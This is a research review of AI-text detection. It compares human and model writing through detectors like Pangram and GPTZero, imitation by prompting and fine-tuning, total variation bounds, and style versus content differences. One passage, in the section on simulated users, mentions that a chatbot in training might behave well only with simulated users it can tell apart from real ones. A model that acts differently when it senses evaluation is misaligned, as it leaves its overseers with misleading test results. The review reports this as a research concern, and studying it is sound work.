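*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles with text from two generations of models. The older models were base models from 2023, such as the original LLaMA and Falcon. The newer ones were GPT-4o and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and Mistral families. Each model received an article's headline and the first three words of its text. The researchers analyzed every sentence with a detailed computer grammar of English written by linguists.

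| Source | Tokens per sentence | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Sentences the grammar could analyze |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 2023–24 | 22.3 | 33% | 93.4% |
| Older base models | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% | 96.4–97.7% |
| New York Times, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% | 94.8% |
| Newer tuned models | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% | 97.9–98.5% |

The newspaper's writing barely changed between the two periods. The older models wrote slightly shorter sentences than the journalists, with a similar share of short ones. The newer models wrote longer sentences and almost no short ones, a difference large enough to identify many texts by itself.

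The journalists also used more varied grammatical constructions than either generation of models, and the newer models' constructions were the least varied. In the types of word they used, such as proper nouns or verbs that take a certain kind of object, the older models were more varied than the journalists and the newer models were less varied. Gude and colleagues found that the newer models tended to avoid names, dates and quantities. GPT-4o also produced very few quotations.

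Gude and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models are not closer to human writing, at least in news. But all the older models were base models and all the newer ones had post-training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of age from that of post-training. Only the newer models had instructions to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of two or three sentences, which may also have discouraged short sentences. The result is therefore mostly further evidence about post-training.

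Size made little difference within a generation. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the share of short sentences was 4% at 14 billion parameters and 2% at 72 billion, compared with 32% in human writing. Reinhart and colleagues also found that larger models were no closer to human grammar, and Pagan and colleagues found the same for social media replies.

### One detector, successive releases

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested the effect of model age more directly by applying one detector, Pangram 3.3.2, to research abstracts that 23 model versions had rewritten. The share of abstracts that Pangram labeled fully human varied greatly between versions but had no significant relationship with release date (rank correlation 0.25, p = 0.25). GPT-5 was one of the easiest to detect. With only 23 versions, the test could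 have missed a moderate trend in either direction.

*LLMTrace* (2025) found that newer models tended to be easier to detect. It measured detection by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a detector misses machine texts or wrongly flags human ones. One detector's F1 rose by 0.109 with each later year of model release. A second detector's rose by 0.045, which could be chance. The paper attributes the trend to the detectors' training data, which contained plenty of text from recent commercial models but little from small, old ones.

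The opposite happens when a model is too new for a detector's training data. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested detectors on mathematical passages by GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out during the study. Pangram 4 labeled at most a quarter of either model's passages as AI-generated or mixed, and only 8.4% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs. The study's own detector detected 39.5% of those proofs at a false-positive rate of 0.005%. After retraining with a small amount of text from the new models, it detected 78.9%, which raised the lower bound on TV from about 0.39 to 0.79 although GPT-6's writing had not changed. Pangram had similarly often missed research abstracts by GPT 5.4 until it was updated.

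A fairer way to compare models is to train a separate detector for each. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) did so for seven models, and every detector had a high AUROC on essays from its own model.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, had 15 general-purpose models from three generations write 1,000 short texts each. The same 15 models then judged all these texts, along with 1,000 by people. The table gives the average error rates for each generation of detectors:

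| Detectors | Missed, 2023–early 2024 writers | Missed, 2024–25 writers | Missed, 2026 writers | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

On average, the 2026 detectors missed about twice as many texts by 2026 models as by older ones, so the newest text seems harder to detect. But some of these detectors were weak. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of at least 99.7% on every older model and at least 98.6% on every 2026 model except itself (94.2%). Claude Opus 4.7's texts were the hardest for the 15 detectors on average, yet Gemini judged them with 98.9% accuracy, which gives a lower bound on TV of about 0.98. Some of this accuracy may come from memory, because the human texts were from a public collection that the newer models could have seen in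 training.

### Where capability and human-likeness part

Pretraining makes a model both more capable and closer to existing text, but post-training can make it more capable while moving it further from that text. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models' own writing more predictable to them but increased their loss on human text. Because the entropy of human text is fixed, the whole increase is an increase in KL divergence. The largest tuned models' writing was more predictable to them than human writing was, whereas base models' writing was less predictable to them than human writing.

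Developers want some of this divergence. A model that matched human writing exactly would make factual and logical mistakes as often as people do. Training a model to give correct answers removes many of those mistakes, and a detector could in principle use their absence to identify machine-generated text.

More capable models are also better at recognizing machine text. Desai and colleagues found that general-purpose models' accuracy as detectors had a correlation of 0.94 with their scores on an index of general capability. These models can evidently recognize features that distinguish machine writing from human writing, even though their own default prose still has them.

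## How close does a model come when it is asked or trained to imitate?

Part of the difference between machine and human text is a default style that a model can drop when it has human writing to copy. Putting sample passages in the prompt usually removes only some of the difference. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller collection of texts, can remove much more. But a new classifier that researchers trained on the imitations could still distinguish them from human writing.

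### Imitating a writer from a few samples

In 2026 the research group Epoch AI collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before 2022. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject the model chose. The same model then wrote about that subject from a short prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", with no author to imitate. This produced 297 imitations and 297 texts from short prompts.

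Pangram 3.3.2 caught every plainly prompted text and flagged no human passages. It missed 30 imitations, 25 of them in scientific writing. Because it had no false positives, the lower bound on total variation distance (TV) is simply the share of machine texts it flagged:

| Kind of writing | Plain texts missed | Imitations missed | Lower bound on TV, imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0 of 99 | 1 of 99 | 0.99 |
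| Blogs | 0 of 99 | 4 of 99 | 0.96 |
| Scientific writing | 0 of 99 | 25 of 99 | 0.75 |
| All | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 | 0.90 |

The bound for the plain texts is 1.00, or about 0.98 after allowing for sampling error. GPTZero's bound fell from 0.99 for plain texts to 0.89 for imitations. A third detector, Originality.ai, missed one plain text and 53 imitations, so its bound fell from 0.96 to 0.78. It also wrongly flagged 19 human passages, which lowers both its bounds by about 0.04.

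Pangram sometimes labels a passage "Mixed", meaning part human and part machine, which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting "Mixed" as a flag instead raises Pangram's overall bound for imitations to 0.94 and adds no false positives, because no human passage received that label.

Gemini wrote 16 of the 25 scientific imitations that Pangram missed, and those 16 were nearly half of the 33 it wrote. One possible reason is copying. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three product reviews by each of 100 Amazon reviewers and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They measured style with a neural network trained to give similar embeddings to texts by the same author. By this measure, 32.5% of the reviews by Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier version, passed as the target author's, while no other model exceeded 2.5%.

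Gemini 3 Pro reused about 700 of the reviewers' sentences word for word in each set of 200 reviews, even when instructed not to copy. The reviewers repeated only 58 sentences between one set of three reviews and another. If Gemini 3.1 Pro also copied sentences in Epoch AI's test, some of the passages that Pangram missed were partly human text.

Gupta and Ishihara also trained new classifiers to sort reviews into seven sources, people and the six models. The classifiers correctly labeled more than 95% of the human reviews but less than 74% of Gemini's. When they mislabeled a Gemini review, they most often labeled it as human. Some of their accuracy may come from formatting. Several contractions, such as "I've" and "it's", appear twice among the classifiers' most useful words, which suggests that the classifiers treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters.

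Older models varied widely in how much writing samples helped them. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite texts by 400 ordinary people from a summary, with or without five samples of the person's writing. With samples, the share of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails that GPTZero labeled human rose from 2% to 54%, which lowers the bound on TV from 0.97 to 0.45. For GPT-4o's emails, the share rose only from 0.1% to 17%, and for its news articles, blogs and Reddit posts, it stayed below 1%. Going from two samples to ten made little difference. The models always picked the most probable token, which makes text more predictable and may account for some of what GPTZero detected.

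A model can also seem to match an author because it is writing about the same subject. In the same study, a program that tests whether two texts share an author attributed 95% of GPT-4o's news articles to the journalist when the model had seen samples of the journalist's writing, and 93% when it had seen none. The program was therefore probably responding mostly to the subject.

### One-sentence replies on social media

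Pagan and colleagues tested imitation on much shorter texts. Nine open models wrote one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Each reply imitated a particular user or, on Bluesky, a group of similar users. For each model and platform, the researchers trained a new classifier based on BERT, an older language model, on equal numbers of human and machine replies.

The first test used what they considered the standard method, a prompt that describes the user's interests and style. Classifier accuracy never fell below 85%, which puts TV at 0.70 or more for a single reply. They then compared five strategies, starting from a prompt with no information about the user and adding one element at a time:

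| Element added | Effect on classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| Description of the user, written by GPT-4o | Little change, sometimes a slight rise |
| Ten of the user's earlier replies | Down about 2 to 6 percentage points |
| Relevant earlier posts by the user | Down about 2 to 10 points |
| Fine-tuning on the training replies | Mixed, with large rises for some models |

Examples of a person's writing helped, but a description of it did not. With the best strategy for each model, accuracy was usually between 75% and 85% for base models, and instruction-tuned models came closer to the base models than before. In most cases, accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points when the model wrote 20 candidates and a separate classifier chose the one it rated most human. Pagan and colleagues summarize the final range as 70–80%, which gives a lower bound on TV of 0.4 to 0.6.

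Llama 3.1 70B, the only large model, did no better than the smaller ones and sometimes did worse. Post-training cannot explain why it had no advantage, because it was a base model and the comparison included the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of the remaining gap may exist because the models were told to write one sentence, while people replying on social media have no such limit. Word count was among the most useful features for separating human from machine replies on Bluesky and Reddit. Differences in emotional tone also remained with the best strategies.

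Pagan and colleagues also checked whether the models' replies matched the real users' replies in meaning. They measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each model reply and the real one, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The strategies that made replies harder to detect lowered the median similarity from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. Picking the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply raised the medians to 0.36 and 0.32, but did not consistently make the replies harder to detect. Picking the most human-looking candidate gave medians of 0.19 and 0.17.

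They conclude that passing as human and keeping the meaning are competing goals, but within a set of candidates the two look closer to unrelated. Picking from 20 candidates by each goal gave the same reply 5–10% of the time. Unrelated choices would agree 5% of the time, and competing ones should agree less often. It is also unclear how similar in meaning a perfect imitation would be to the person's actual reply. A person who answered the same post twice might make two different points, and a model that stays close to the post's subject could score higher than the person's second answer.

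### Fine-tuning on social media posts

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on 2,000 Twitter posts from 2019 on random topics. For the test, the models wrote posts from short descriptions of a topic and a stance, taken from human posts on 11 controversial subjects such as Brexit and climate change. The table compares GPTZero with a new classifier trained on each model's output.

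| Model | New classifier, original model | New classifier, fine-tuned | GPTZero, original model | GPTZero, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 94.5% | 49.4% |

The new classifier's accuracy fell by 28 points for GPT-4o, which lowers the bound on total variation distance from nearly 1 to 0.43. GPTZero did no better than guessing on any of the fine-tuned models.

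These results are less at odds with those of Pagan and colleagues than they first seem, because all four models here were instruction-tuned. In the earlier test, fine-tuning tended to help instruction-tuned models and to backfire on base models, which have little assistant style to lose. Size did seem to matter here, since the larger model in each family was harder to detect after fine-tuning, but two pairs of models are weak evidence.

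A further experiment suggests that fine-tuning removed the default voice almost completely. Dawkins and colleagues trained a classifier on posts by the original GPT-4o and tested it on posts by the fine-tuned version. It was 50.5% accurate, so the features that identified the original model's posts were almost useless for identifying the fine-tuned model's. A classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's posts was 71.9% accurate in this experiment, so it must have relied on other differences.

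Some of those differences may be between two kinds of human writing. The original GPT-4o used more hashtags than the human posts in the test, while the fine-tuned version used fewer. People posting about political campaigns and movements probably use more hashtags than people posting about random topics, and the fine-tuned version had learned from the second group. Even a model that imitated its training posts perfectly could be distinguishable from the human posts in the test.

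### Fine-tuning on one author's books

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked models and graduate-trained writers for literary excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, training each copy to reproduce passages from descriptions of their content.

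Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% (one in 30) of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither detector flagged any human excerpts, so Pangram's lower bound on total variation (TV) distance falls from 0.97 for prompting to 0.03 for fine-tuning. Graduate-trained readers preferred the human imitations to the prompted ones, but they chose the fine-tuned excerpts over the human ones about 74% of the time for faithfulness to the author's style and 58% of the time for quality.

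Fine-tuning on books can also make a model reproduce human text verbatim. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and two other models on a similar task, expanding plot summaries into passages. The models then reproduced long stretches of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, sometimes more than 460 words in a row. Models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, which the models had presumably memorized in pretraining. Training on machine-written stories led to little such copying.

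Chakrabarty and colleagues checked for copying and found no verbatim text from the fine-tuning books and little overlap with the original passages. Those checks might miss phrases from other authors' books. Still, recitation of whole paragraphs seems unlikely to explain the result, because even when Liu and colleagues collected matches from 100 attempts at each passage, most of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine words.

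### Why the results disagree

Pangram can barely distinguish fine-tuned literary excerpts from human writing, while a newly trained classifier finds a clear difference between fine-tuned social media posts and human ones. These results probably differ mainly because the classifiers do. Pangram and GPTZero are fixed detectors that learned from other machine texts, presumably mostly in the models' default voices. On the fine-tuned GPT-4o's posts, GPTZero's 49.4% would suggest no difference, but the new classifier's 71.6% shows that there was one. No one trained a new classifier on the literary excerpts, and 30 excerpts would have been too few to train one. The bound of 0.03 is therefore compatible with almost any true distance.

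For the same reason, Epoch AI's comparison does not show that imitation brought the models' scientific writing closer to human writing. Pangram's bound fell from 1.00 to 0.75, but a classifier trained on such imitations might have caught most of the 25 that Pangram missed.

A 450-word excerpt contains far more evidence than a one-sentence reply, so if the classifiers were equally good, the literary excerpts should have been easier to detect. Because single replies are so short, 70% accuracy on them also indicates a larger difference between human and machine writing than it seems to. If a classifier were right about 70% of both human and machine replies, and its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 21 replies from one account would be right about 97% of the time. Mistakes about one account are probably not independent, so the real figure would be lower.

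The amount of training data seems to matter much less than whether a model is fine-tuned at all. Judging by the reported costs, Chakrabarty and colleagues used roughly one to eleven million tokens per author, but readers liked the imitations of authors with small bodies of work about as much as the others. Dawkins and colleagues used far less text, with perhaps 100,000 tokens in 2,000 social media posts. Going from 800 to 2,000 posts lowered the new classifier's accuracy only from 72.3% to 71.6% for GPT-4o, and by 2 to 4 points for the other models.

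Tests with human judges can overstate how closely a model imitates people. In the study by Dawkins and colleagues, people identified the source of posts with 61% accuracy for the original GPT-4o and 54% for the fine-tuned version, well below the new classifier's 72%. This matters for simulated users, models that play the customer or questioner so that developers can test a chatbot. In *TRACER* (2026), people saw two dialogues and chose the one they thought involved a real user. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, 61.8% after fine-tuning, and 49.5% after further training of a 7-billion-parameter model. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained with a reward for resembling real users. Human judges preferred its replies to the real ones 57% of the time in one setting and 50% in another.

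*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that researchers should replace such comparisons with a classifier trained on real and simulated responses and updated whenever the simulator changes. The practical reason it gives is that a chatbot in training may learn to behave better only with simulated users if it can tell them from real ones.

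## Is text that passes a detector close to human writing?

Text that passes a detector is not necessarily close to human writing. A detector learns to recognize features of particular models' output, and text passes when it lacks those features. To estimate how far another model's writing is from human writing, researchers have to train a new classifier on that model's output.

### Fixed detectors and new classifiers

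A fixed detector gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between machine-generated and human text, but that bound can be far below the true distance. Testing the detector on more text makes the estimate of the bound more precise without bringing the bound closer to the true distance. Training a new classifier on more text can raise its bound towards the true distance, if the classifier is flexible enough.

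Suppose that older assistants overuse both the word "underscore" and participial clauses. A detector might sort the training texts perfectly by learning only the word or only the clauses. If a new model drops the word but keeps the clauses, its text will pass a detector that learned only the word. *Hitting a Moving Target* makes the general point that many classifiers may separate human text from known machine text, but not all of them will separate it from new machine text.

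The study trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell single sentences in human research abstracts apart from sentences in versions rewritten by another model. When the training and test sentences came from the same model, balanced accuracy was almost always above 89%, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.78 for single sentences. A detector trained on rewrites by Llama 3.3 70B identified only 55% of sentences by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Training a detector took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so training time is rarely a good reason to rely on an old detector.

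Base models show the same contrast. Pangram's flag rate for the base-model continuations collected by Anand and colleagues gives a bound of at most 0.09. But the random forests that Reinhart and colleagues trained on base-model text give bounds of 0.78 to 0.90, and the new classifiers from Pagan and colleagues give at least 0.70, even for one-sentence replies written from a standard prompt. Differences in the models and texts studied are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Xu and colleagues conclude that commercial detectors respond more to traces of instruction tuning and to the surrounding text than to any constant property of machine writing.

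Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, distinguish between detecting whether a person produced a passage and detecting whether the passage resembles human text. If a model recites a paragraph from a novel, the passage resembles human text even though a person didn't produce it. Most users of commercial detectors want to know who produced a text, whereas a distance between distributions measures resemblance.

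### How a commercial detector learns

Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company trained its detector. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, more than half of them reviews. For each human document used in training, a language model wrote a counterpart, which they call a mirror. To mirror a restaurant review, for example, the prompt gave the restaurant's name, the star rating and the approximate length. This makes it harder for the classifier to rely on differences in topic or length.

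They trained a classifier on 40,000 texts for each kind of writing. Adding more randomly chosen texts hardly improved it, because most were already easy to classify. They then ran the classifier on the remaining human documents, collected some that it wrongly flagged as machine-generated, and had language models mirror those. They added both sets to the training data and retrained the classifier, repeating the process until it stopped improving. The false-positive rate on human documents kept out of training fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

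This procedure searches for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags, but not for machine texts that it misses. That suits customers who worry about false accusations. When Pangram (2026) announced version 3.3 of the detector, it promised never to flag more human text in order to catch more machine text. A flag from such a detector is therefore strong evidence of machine writing, while a pass is much weaker evidence of human writing.

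Later versions are language models fine-tuned to classify text, and they don't separately measure how predictable the text is. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) analyzes text held out from the training data for version 3.3.2. It lists 26 model versions as sources, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and identifies none of them as a base model.

They also found that the detector's internal activations contain more information than its final score. Some machine text altered by commercial rewriting tools is hard for the detector to catch, but a simple classifier trained on the activations separated human, machine and altered text with 98% accuracy. Text can therefore pass a detector even when the detector's network represents it differently from human writing.

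Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) state in *Pangram 3.3* that the detector is meant for long passages in complete sentences. They warn that lists, instructions, templated writing and dense equations are more likely to cause false positives. The company itself measured false-positive rates of 0.02% for English academic writing and 0.49% for poetry.

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916 for the next version. Those two error rates would imply an AUROC of at least 0.996, so the figures must come from different texts or different scores.

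In May 2026, Pangram acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. The company had reported catching 99.5% of GPT 5.4's text, but at about the same time, *Hitting a Moving Target* found that most of that model's research abstracts passed as human. The paper suggests that text length or the study's choice of prompt and data may explain the difference. A detection rate for one kind of text may not apply to another, even with the same detector and model.

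Pangram's *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) argues that detection will keep working because each model is in effect a single author with recognizable habits. It calls the idea that detection depends on a shrinking statistical distance between machine and human text a "mischaracterization". But habits identify an author only if they make the distribution of that author's text differ from that of other people's, so the argument amounts to a prediction that the distance will not reach zero.

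### Error rates in outside tests

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Three of the detectors were commercial. The fourth was an older RoBERTa classifier trained on the output of GPT-2. The table gives the share of human passages that each detector wrongly flagged:

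| Kind of writing | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 53% |
| Résumés | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 69% |
| News | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 78% |
| Blogs | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 65% |
| Amazon reviews | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 31% |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 52% |

Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds that worked best on these same passages, so the figures show each detector at its best. Pangram's error rates on longer passages were also close to zero when the thresholds were set in other ways.

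On Amazon reviews, the RoBERTa classifier missed 51% of the texts written by GPT-4.1 and flagged about 31% of the human ones, which gives a lower bound on total variation distance (TV) of about 0.2. Pangram missed none and flagged 0.5% of the human ones, which gives a lower bound of more than 0.99. Someone with only the older RoBERTa classifier might have concluded that GPT-4.1 wrote reviews much as people do.

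Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on web pages collected between 2019 and 2021, when machine text was rare. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 pages. They also tested a smaller open model from the same company, with its threshold set to flag 1% of human texts in a standard test collection. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only web pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them.

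On a collection of non-English machine text, Pangram 4 missed 29% of the texts and the open model missed 64%. The two detectors tend to miss the same texts. In a large English test collection, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the machine texts that the open model had missed, but only 4% of those the open model had caught. Passing both detectors is therefore not much stronger evidence of closeness to human writing than passing one.

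On unfamiliar text, a detector can wrongly flag human writing or miss machine writing. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) trained a BERT classifier on one large collection and found it 95% accurate on new texts from that collection. Its accuracy fell to 77% on a collection of research abstracts, because it flagged 46% of the human abstracts as machine-written. On a third collection, which includes informal writing from Reddit, its accuracy was 66%, and it missed 41% of the machine texts.

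A new detection method was 98% accurate on the abstracts but only 51% accurate on the third collection, where it missed 96% of the machine-generated texts. That accuracy implies a total variation (TV) distance of at least about 0.02. Another classifier, trained on the same data, was 76% accurate on the third collection, so the true distance is at least 0.52.

### Non-native writers

In the best-known failure on unfamiliar human writing, a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, detectors wrongly flagged, on average, well over half of 91 essays by non-native English speakers as machine-generated. Emi and Spero suggest that the essays' simple language may have caused this. Simple wording is easy for a language model to predict, so a detector that looks for predictable text will tend to flag it.

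Commercial detectors now do much better on these essays. According to Emi and Spero, GPTZero's updated October 2023 model flagged 7.7% of them, or 1.1% not counting those it marked only as possibly containing AI text. Pangram's 2024 detector flagged none. Its developers did not train it on these essays, but their pool of human documents included 165,000 others by English learners.

Finding no false positives in only 91 essays is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. The essays have also been public since 2023, and Masrour and colleagues themselves warn against relying on published test collections because developers can easily train on them. Emi and Spero report stronger evidence from larger tests, with no false positives among 3,907 essays by school students learning English and a rate of 0.09% among 5,600 essays by undergraduates in Asia. These are the company's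 own results, and they do not show how often other detectors flag non-native writers' work as machine-generated.

### When the human collection contains machine text

An accurate classifier can still give a misleading distance if some of the texts labeled human came from a machine. Suppose that a share m of a supposedly human collection C comes from the model being measured, and the rest comes from people. For any set of texts A, the difference between the model's probability and the collection's is

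$$M(A) - C(A) = M(A) - (1-m)H(A) - mM(A) = (1-m)\,[M(A)-H(A)].$$

Every gap shrinks by the same factor, so the largest one does too:

$$\mathrm{TV}(C,M) = (1-m)\,\mathrm{TV}(H,M).$$

A detector that flags 97% of the model's texts and no human ones gives a bound of 0.97. If 24% of the human collection came from the model, the detector would flag about 23% of that collection. These would look like false positives, although the detector had flagged no human text, and the bound would fall to 0.74.

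The 24% figure is Visokay and colleagues' estimate for web pages in August 2026, and the machine text on those pages comes from many models. If the machine text in C comes from sources other than the model being measured, the measured TV can differ from the true one by up to m in either direction. A base model that matched human writing exactly could appear up to 0.24 away from recent web text, because that text includes assistants' output. Dividing the measured TV by 1 − m corrects it only when the machine text in C comes from the model being measured, prompted in the same way.

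Researchers could run a detector on recent text and discard whatever it flags, but machine texts that pass would stay in the collection. The detector's false-positive rate on the remaining text would also be zero, because everything it flagged had been removed. Desai and colleagues had a related problem with news articles published after the newest models were released. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram 4.1 had labeled human, and nobody could verify which detector was right.

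Older collections avoid most of this contamination, but Desai and colleagues still had to exclude some supposedly pre-2022 web text because it had AI-written summaries attached. Older text also becomes less representative as human writing changes. To measure this, *Hitting a Moving Target* trained classifiers on research abstracts from 2010 and tested them on later ones. The share of human sentences they labeled correctly fell from 86% for 2010 to 73% for 2020, before ChatGPT existed. A widely used method for estimating how much of a collection is machine-written gave 15% for the 2020 sentences.

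The study also tried training a classifier without verified human text, using known machine text and an unlabeled mixture of human and machine text from the same year. The classifier learns to recognize the known machine text while flagging as little of the mixture as possible. It correctly labeled 90% of human sentences from both 2010 and 2020, but it was worse at catching machine text. The alternative is to pay people to write under supervision, which is expensive, and they may write differently than they otherwise would.

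The value of m also depends on how researchers classify edited text. Some of the test collections that Desai and colleagues used count human text as machine-written if a model has processed it, even when the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. Dycke and colleagues recorded 99 people writing essays and scientific texts, sometimes with a model's help. In the 258 texts written with help, the model typically supplied 77% of the tokens. When Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on these texts, the open Pangram model flagged 94% and Binoculars flagged 34%.

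People may also pick up a model's vocabulary from reading its output and use it in their own writing. In that case the human distribution has moved towards the model's, and the smaller distance is real. A comparison with texts from before 2022 would miss that change.

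## Are the remaining differences style or behaviour?

Detectors could be picking up differences in how human and machine texts are phrased, in what they say, or in both. One view is that detectors mostly respond to harmless habits. A model that writes "underscore" where a person would write "show" can still give the same advice, and its developer could train the habit away without changing anything a user cares about. The opposing view is that wording and content come from the same process. People write from experience and for a purpose, while a post-trained model writes what its training rewarded, so a detectable difference is evidence that they choose what to say differently. On this view, removing the telltale words would hide that difference without changing what causes it.

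The evidence supports a mixture. Much of what detectors use is phrasing, but models also make different choices about content.

### What the distance between texts implies about their content

Take any summary g of a text, such as the decision it recommends or the facts it asserts. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, the summaries from two sources can't be further apart than the full texts:

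$$\mathrm{TV}(g(H),g(M)) \le \mathrm{TV}(H,M).$$

Summarizing texts cannot increase the total variation distance (TV) between two sources. TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that the sources give to any one set of outcomes, and each set of summaries corresponds to the set of texts that produce them. Any gap between the summaries is therefore also a gap between the texts. The inequality also holds for KL divergence and for random summaries, such as those a language model writes, provided that the summary depends only on the text and not on its source.

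Suppose that people and two imaginary models answer a question about whether to repair or replace an old boiler:

| Answer | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd fix it." | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| "I'd get a new one." | 30% | 0% | 90% |
| "Repair is advisable." | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| "Replacement is advisable." | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Model A never uses a sentence that people use, so its TV from people is 1 and a detector can be right every time. But it recommends repair exactly as often as people do, so the TV between the recommendations is 0. Model B phrases its answers just as people do, so a detector that looked only at phrasing would do no better than guessing. Its recommendations, however, differ from people's by a TV of 0.6. The TV between the full answers is also 0.6, so the best detector would be 80% accurate. Someone who ranked the two models by detectability would wrongly pick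 Model B as the better guide to human advice.

KL divergence can be split exactly into the two kinds of difference. If r is the recommendation, the chain rule gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M) = \mathrm{KL}(H_r\,\|\,M_r) + \mathbb{E}_{r\sim H}\big[\mathrm{KL}(H(\cdot\mid r)\,\|\,M(\cdot\mid r))\big].$$

The first term compares the recommendations, and the second compares the wording of answers that recommend the same thing. For Model B the total is about 1.03 nats, all from the first term. For Model A the first term is zero, and the second is infinite because people use sentences that the model would never produce. The split depends on the choice of summary, since everything the summary leaves out counts as wording. If Model A added a warning about carbon monoxide to every answer, the warning would count as wording here, although it might matter more to the user than the recommendation.

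A detector's results give only a lower bound on the TV between full texts, so they can't rule out large differences in behaviour. An upper bound of 0.05 would mean that no recommendation, false claim or threat could be more than five percentage points more common in one source than in the other. That limit would apply only to the kind of prompt tested, so a model that matched people on restaurant reviews could still differ from them when writing about boilers.

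### What changes along with the style

Anand and colleagues found that removing one internal direction made many models' text much harder to detect, while a judge still found it more relevant than base-model text in about 95% of comparisons. This is the best evidence for the view that the remaining differences are harmless habits. But relevance is a loose test of content, because two opinion pieces can both be on topic and reach opposite conclusions.

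Pagan and colleagues found that even some of the harder-to-detect models differed from people in topic and emotional tone. A model asked only to reword a text can also change its content. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, two raters compared research abstracts with rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick. Both independently noted that the rewrites lost specific details, changed the notation and used abbreviations without defining them.

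Rewording can also remove information about the writer. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B polish or rephrase texts by people whose traits were known. The meaning stayed close to the original by their measure, with 87% of embedding similarities above 0.95. They trained classifiers to predict the traits from the original texts, then applied the classifiers to the rewritten ones. The table gives the mean F1 scores.

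| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Gender | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Political affiliation | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Personality | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Empathy | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
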